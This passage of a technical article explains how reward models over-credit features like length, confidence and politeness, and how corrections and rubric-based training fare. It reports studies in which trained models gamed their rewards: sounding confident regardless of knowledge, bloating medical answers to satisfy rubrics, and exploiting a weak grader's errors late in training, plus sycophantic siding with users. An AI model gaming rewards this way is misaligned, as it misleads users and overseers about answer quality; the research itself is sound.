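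Developers can ask an approver whether she endorses an influence, but if they are going to train on her ratings, it matters more whether those ratings change when they disclose the influence to her. The facts they disclose don't have to be statistics.

| Feature | What the tester discloses | What should change | What may properly remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Both recipes contain the same eight facts | The bonus for the wordy recipe disappears | A deduction for reading time |
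| Confidence | This chatbot is right equally often when it hedges | The bonus for sounding sure disappears | Nothing, if only correctness matters |
| Clarity | The smooth proof reads just as well with numbers that make it false | Trust in the smooth proof falls | Some credit for easy reading |
| Politeness | Kind replies from this source are no more accurate | Any extra trust in the facts disappears | Credit for comfort |

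An approver may also change her rating because she guesses what the tester wants. Disclosures that should raise approval partly check for this. An approver who had given source 1's confident answers a bonus of only 0.10 should raise it to about 0.30 when she learns that source's record. If she took every disclosure as a hint to mark the feature down, she would lower it instead. The tester can also disclose something irrelevant, such as the day the chatbot wrote the answer, which should change nothing.

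Disclosure can't undo every effect of a feature. If a rater missed an error because the answer sounded authoritative, telling her that the tone means nothing won't show her the error. She may lower her rating a little, but not by as much as the error deserves. To find the error, she would have to check the answer again, preferably in a version with a plainer tone.

The tester also has to disclose the right facts. "The extra 160 words contain no needed facts" is true of both the wordy recipe and the recipe with history, but a reader who enjoys food history would want to know which one she was getting. If the disclosure leaves this out, she could give up a preference she had good reason to keep.

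### One rule for every feature

All five designs are attempts to apply one rule: approval should depend on a feature only as far as the feature bears on worth in that context. Let $W$ be an answer's worth to the person who asked, and let $K$ be everything the approver knows about the request, the source and the content. The justified bonus for a feature is then

$$\mathbb{E}[W \mid \text{with the feature}, K] - \mathbb{E}[W \mid \text{without it}, K],$$

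where $\mathbb{E}$ means the expected value. A human baseline estimates this difference by asking people, and Crome estimates what goes into $W$ by asking a language model. RRM changes the request, and the last two designs change what the approver knows about the feature. Screening off follows from the rule as well, because $K$ includes whatever the approver has already checked.

With this rule, testers don't need ad hoc rulings about confidence. Nearly everyone agrees that right answers are worth more than wrong ones, and the bonuses of 0.30 and 0 follow from the two records before anyone rates an answer. A tester who dislikes confident chatbots would still have to accept the 0.30. The order that Fein and colleagues require is a weaker ruling of the same kind, because it fixes only the direction of the change, not its size.

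For length, somebody also has to decide how much the reader's time matters. Suppose a longer recipe adds 160 words and one useful fact, worth 2 points. If we deduct half a point per hundred words, the longer recipe is better by 1.2 points. If we deduct 2 points per hundred words for a cook with a chicken in the oven, it is worse by 1.2. The rule applies equally well to both readers, but it doesn't set the deduction for either.

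Using a single penalty is still better than ruling separately on length, caveats and introductions, because separate rulings don't have to be consistent with each other. A tester who deducts half a point per hundred words for padding has to deduct the same for a long, polite introduction, a list of caveats and a thorough answer that he likes. If he writes the penalty down first, some of the results will probably conflict with his preferences.

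Disclosure can test a claim that some feature adds to an answer's worth, which helps answer the objection that worth is elastic enough to justify anything. For example, a developer whose chatbot pads its answers might say that users enjoy the impression of effort, and that this enjoyment is part of the answers' worth. If users withdraw their approval on learning that the extra words are empty, their enjoyment depended on a mistake. If they still want the words, the developer has a point, and the tester misjudged how much reading time matters to those users.

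The rule helps least with politeness, because most of the dispute is about how much politeness is worth. Two developers might agree that the veiled reply about the café pleases its reader more than the polite one but is less likely to show him that the plan will fail. They could still disagree about how much clarity to give up for a reader already in despair. More ratings would show what readers like, and a disclosure would show what this reader thinks once he knows the verdict, but the developers would still have to decide whether to spare him the verdict.

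## What happens when a system is trained on the corrected approval

Counterfactual tests evaluate an approver on existing answers. Training a chatbot on the approver's scores changes the answers the chatbot writes. A feature that used to be good evidence may then become poor evidence, because the chatbot learns to produce the feature whether or not it can also produce what the feature used to indicate.

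### How training wears out a cue

Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the chatbot close to its original way of writing. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result for each question is

$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{answer}) \propto P_{\text{before}}(\text{answer}) \times e^{\text{score}/\beta}.$$

Suppose a chatbot knows the answers to half of the questions it gets and guesses wrongly at the rest. It sounds confident 90% of the time when it knows the answer and 10% of the time when it doesn't, so 90% of its confident answers are right. Suppose a reward model therefore gives confident answers 3 extra points. If $\beta$ is 1, training multiplies the odds of a confident answer by $e^3$, or about 20, on every question. The chatbot now sounds confident 99% of the time when it knows the answer and 69% of the time when it doesn't. It knows as much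 as before, but only 59% of its confident answers are right.

The padded answers lost their value as evidence in the same way. A developer who notices the problem can correct the reward model for padding, but the chatbot then learns to produce whatever other features still earn points.

### A penalty on length

Lamparth and colleagues tested this on a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained it on the scores of a recent reward model, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens, and ran each version four times with different random seeds. The table compares training without a penalty to training with the 8-point penalty.

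| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Trivia questions answered correctly in the model's own words | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice results would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left the original model's confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

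Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that a correction for one feature shifts the pressure of training onto another. They argue that a length penalty discourages hedges because hedges take up words, and that reward models already tend to score unhedged answers higher. That plausibly accounts for the rise in confidence, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy fell by 15 percentage points when confidence rose by only 4. The model may also have left out steps that had helped it reach the right answer, in which case most of the penalty's harm didn't come from the rise in confidence.

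Sycophantic replies also tend to be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the post. A penalty on length could therefore encourage a chatbot to side with its users, but in the training experiment sycophancy did not change by a statistically significant amount.

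### What a correction can do

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a chatbot trained on the original scores with one trained on the corrected scores. They check whether the second chatbot's answers are better on average, and whether the correction changed the average level of any spurious feature other than the one it targeted. A feature is spurious if it makes no difference to quality once the other features are fixed.

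| Quality of the answers | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They class the length penalty as harmful substitution, using trivia accuracy as the measure of quality. This assumes that confidence is spurious, although confidence partly indicated which answers were right in the same experiment. The answers got worse whichever label is used, but the label depends on the tester's list of features, as it did with length. If the list leaves out correctness, confidence may count as relevant, and the same result would be classed as overcorrection.

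The outcome can also depend on which answers the developer used to design the correction. A correction based on people's verdicts may succeed where one based on a language model's verdicts fails, even if both remove the same feature.

### Why a fixed set of answers can't tell them apart

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by counting how often it prefers the better answer in a pair. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can reliably distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

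A simplified version of their proof needs two features, length and confidence. Suppose quality is just accuracy, and a reward model adds up length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations. The correction removes length from the sum. In the fixed set, the three are unrelated, and the correction works as intended.

Now a developer uses this reward model to train one of four chatbots. In the chatbots' own answers, length may go with confidence or accuracy. While length earned points, training also increased whatever went with length and reduced whatever went against it. Removing the points for length undoes this. If $\rho_C$ is the correlation of length with confidence in the starting chatbot's answers, and $\rho_A$ its correlation with accuracy, the correction changes the averages after training by

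$$\text{confidence: } -\frac{\rho_C}{\beta}, \qquad \text{accuracy: } -\frac{\rho_A}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta$ at 1, the four chatbots turn out as follows.

| $\rho_C$ | $\rho_A$ | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

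The reward model, the correction and the fixed set are the same in every row, so any score computed from them alone is also the same. Only the starting chatbot differs, and the fixed set contains none of its answers. Adding more features or more answers from the same source to the set wouldn't make the scores differ between rows.

The theorem shows that a good score on fixed answers can't guarantee success, but such scores may still be a useful guide in practice. The theorem also assumes that the test answers don't come from the starting chatbot. If they do, the tester can estimate the outcome by using the formula for $P_{\text{after}}$ to give each answer the weight it would have after training. This works badly when training leads the chatbot to write answers it rarely wrote before, which is when a test matters most.

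### Measuring the new answers

The remedy is to train one chatbot with the correction and one without, then measure quality and several other features in their answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is enough to identify the outcome, and the proof is short because these measurements define the outcomes. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a starting model from a different family. A full training run isn't always necessary, since a tester can use the reward model to select the best of several answers and study the selections.

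Measuring quality is the hard part. A tester who uses the reward model, or a judge that follows the same instructions, may just measure the training score again. The list of features is also never complete, so a good result shows only that the pressure didn't move to any listed feature.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying weaker corrections if the answers got worse. If removing half of length's effect improves the answers, the full correction was too strong. If no partial correction helps, they infer that length carried something useful. But in the last row of the table, length contributes nothing to quality, and every partial correction still lowers accuracy. The test can therefore help in choosing a correction, but it can't establish that length was a reason to approve an answer.

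None of the 30 surveyed methods was published with enough evidence to show that it succeeded. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve improved the trained system's answers, but their papers do not report what happened to a stated list of other features, so the improvement may partly reflect changes in those features. The remaining thirteen were not tested for quality after training. No study checked whether the trained system had become more confident.

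One of the five is the repair for wordiness by Fein and colleagues. Lamparth and Fein, who both worked on it, also led the survey. On fixed pairs of math solutions, the repair looked very effective for the reward model Skywork-Qwen-8B, whose accuracy rose from 71.0% to 81.4% when the correct solution was wordy and stayed at about 85% when it was concise. When Lamparth and colleagues used five repaired reward models to pick the best of several answers, quality improved with four and fell with one.

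They also retested a correction by Huang and colleagues that adjusts scores for length. It reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers to a set of general requests. But during training, a chatbot's answers are compared with its other answers to the same question. Within each question, all four of the newer reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and three had a stronger length preference than before the correction. The overall correlation didn't show this because it combined differences between answers to the same question with differences between questions.

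The training experiment is still narrow evidence for substitution, because it used one small model and one reward model, and no independent group seems to have replicated it yet. Length penalties can also help. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a method with a length penalty kept answers at a stable length and improved accuracy, while the same method without the penalty produced ever longer answers. The task and rewards were different, so this doesn't contradict Lamparth and colleagues, but it suggests that the harm isn't inevitable.

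The method also misses substitution onto features that are only partly informative, because it counts them as relevant. The paper leaves this problem to future work.

### Longer answers from a list of reasons

Developers can try to avoid these problems by directly rewarding the reasons to approve an answer, but answers can still get longer even when length isn't one of the criteria. In rubric-based training, each question comes with a list of weighted criteria, such as "lists at least three symptoms". A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight.

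Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical questions. The average length of its answers grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they applied the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without them. The table gives their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

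| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were lopsided. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. It is much easier to list facts that a good answer should mention than to list every way it could be bloated or wrong. As training went on, longer answers tended to meet more of the rewarding criteria and no more of the penalizing ones.

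This evidence is correlational, and each version of the training ran only once. The judges also had instructions to rate a long answer with several mistakes below a shorter accurate one, so some of their preference for the original model came from those instructions. On questions from HealthBench, a separate medical test, the answers grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and overall quality fell by only 0.24 points.

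*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Training on rubric criteria alone made answers meet more of the criteria, but their factual accuracy collapsed. Training on factual accuracy alone led one model to write much shorter answers early in training, because shorter answers contain fewer unsupported claims. Meeting the criteria and being accurate both make an answer better, but training on only one improved it at the expense of the other.

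*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes Mahmoud and colleagues for documenting the graders' weaknesses without explaining what causes them. It proposes deliberately giving graders known biases so that researchers can watch how each affects training.

### Renewing the verdict

Mahmoud and colleagues also show that a grader applying the same rubrics throughout can become less reliable as training adapts the answers to its mistakes. They looked at criteria that an answer had just started to earn credit for, and measured the share of that credit that three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader on medical questions, the share rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

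The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader improved on HealthBench from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, while the scores GPT-4o-mini gave it kept rising. A tester who approved the grader at step 200 would have missed the decline, and a test only at the end would have shown a modest overall gain. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also finds that models start exploiting the grader late in training, and has a stronger judge grade the same answers at regular points during training.

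A counterfactual test needs the same treatment, because its result applies only to a particular population of answers. In the example of the chatbot that guesses, confident answers were right 90% of the time before training and hedged ones 10%. If a right answer is worth one point, the justified bonus for confidence was 0.80. After training it is below 0.60, so an approver who gave the right bonus before and still treats every pair of answers the same way is now too generous.

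The tester therefore has to collect answers from the trained chatbot, check how often the confident ones are right, and build new counterfactual pairs from them. She also has to look at features she didn't correct. If she finds a new problem and the developer corrects it, the next round of training can again push the chatbot toward other features that raise approval.

After training, a verdict that treats a feature such as length or confidence as evidence of a good answer may no longer hold, so the tester applies the same rule to the new answers. Verdicts about what the request itself calls for still hold. An 80-word biography is too long for a 50-word form however much the system is trained, and a widow still deserves a kind reply.
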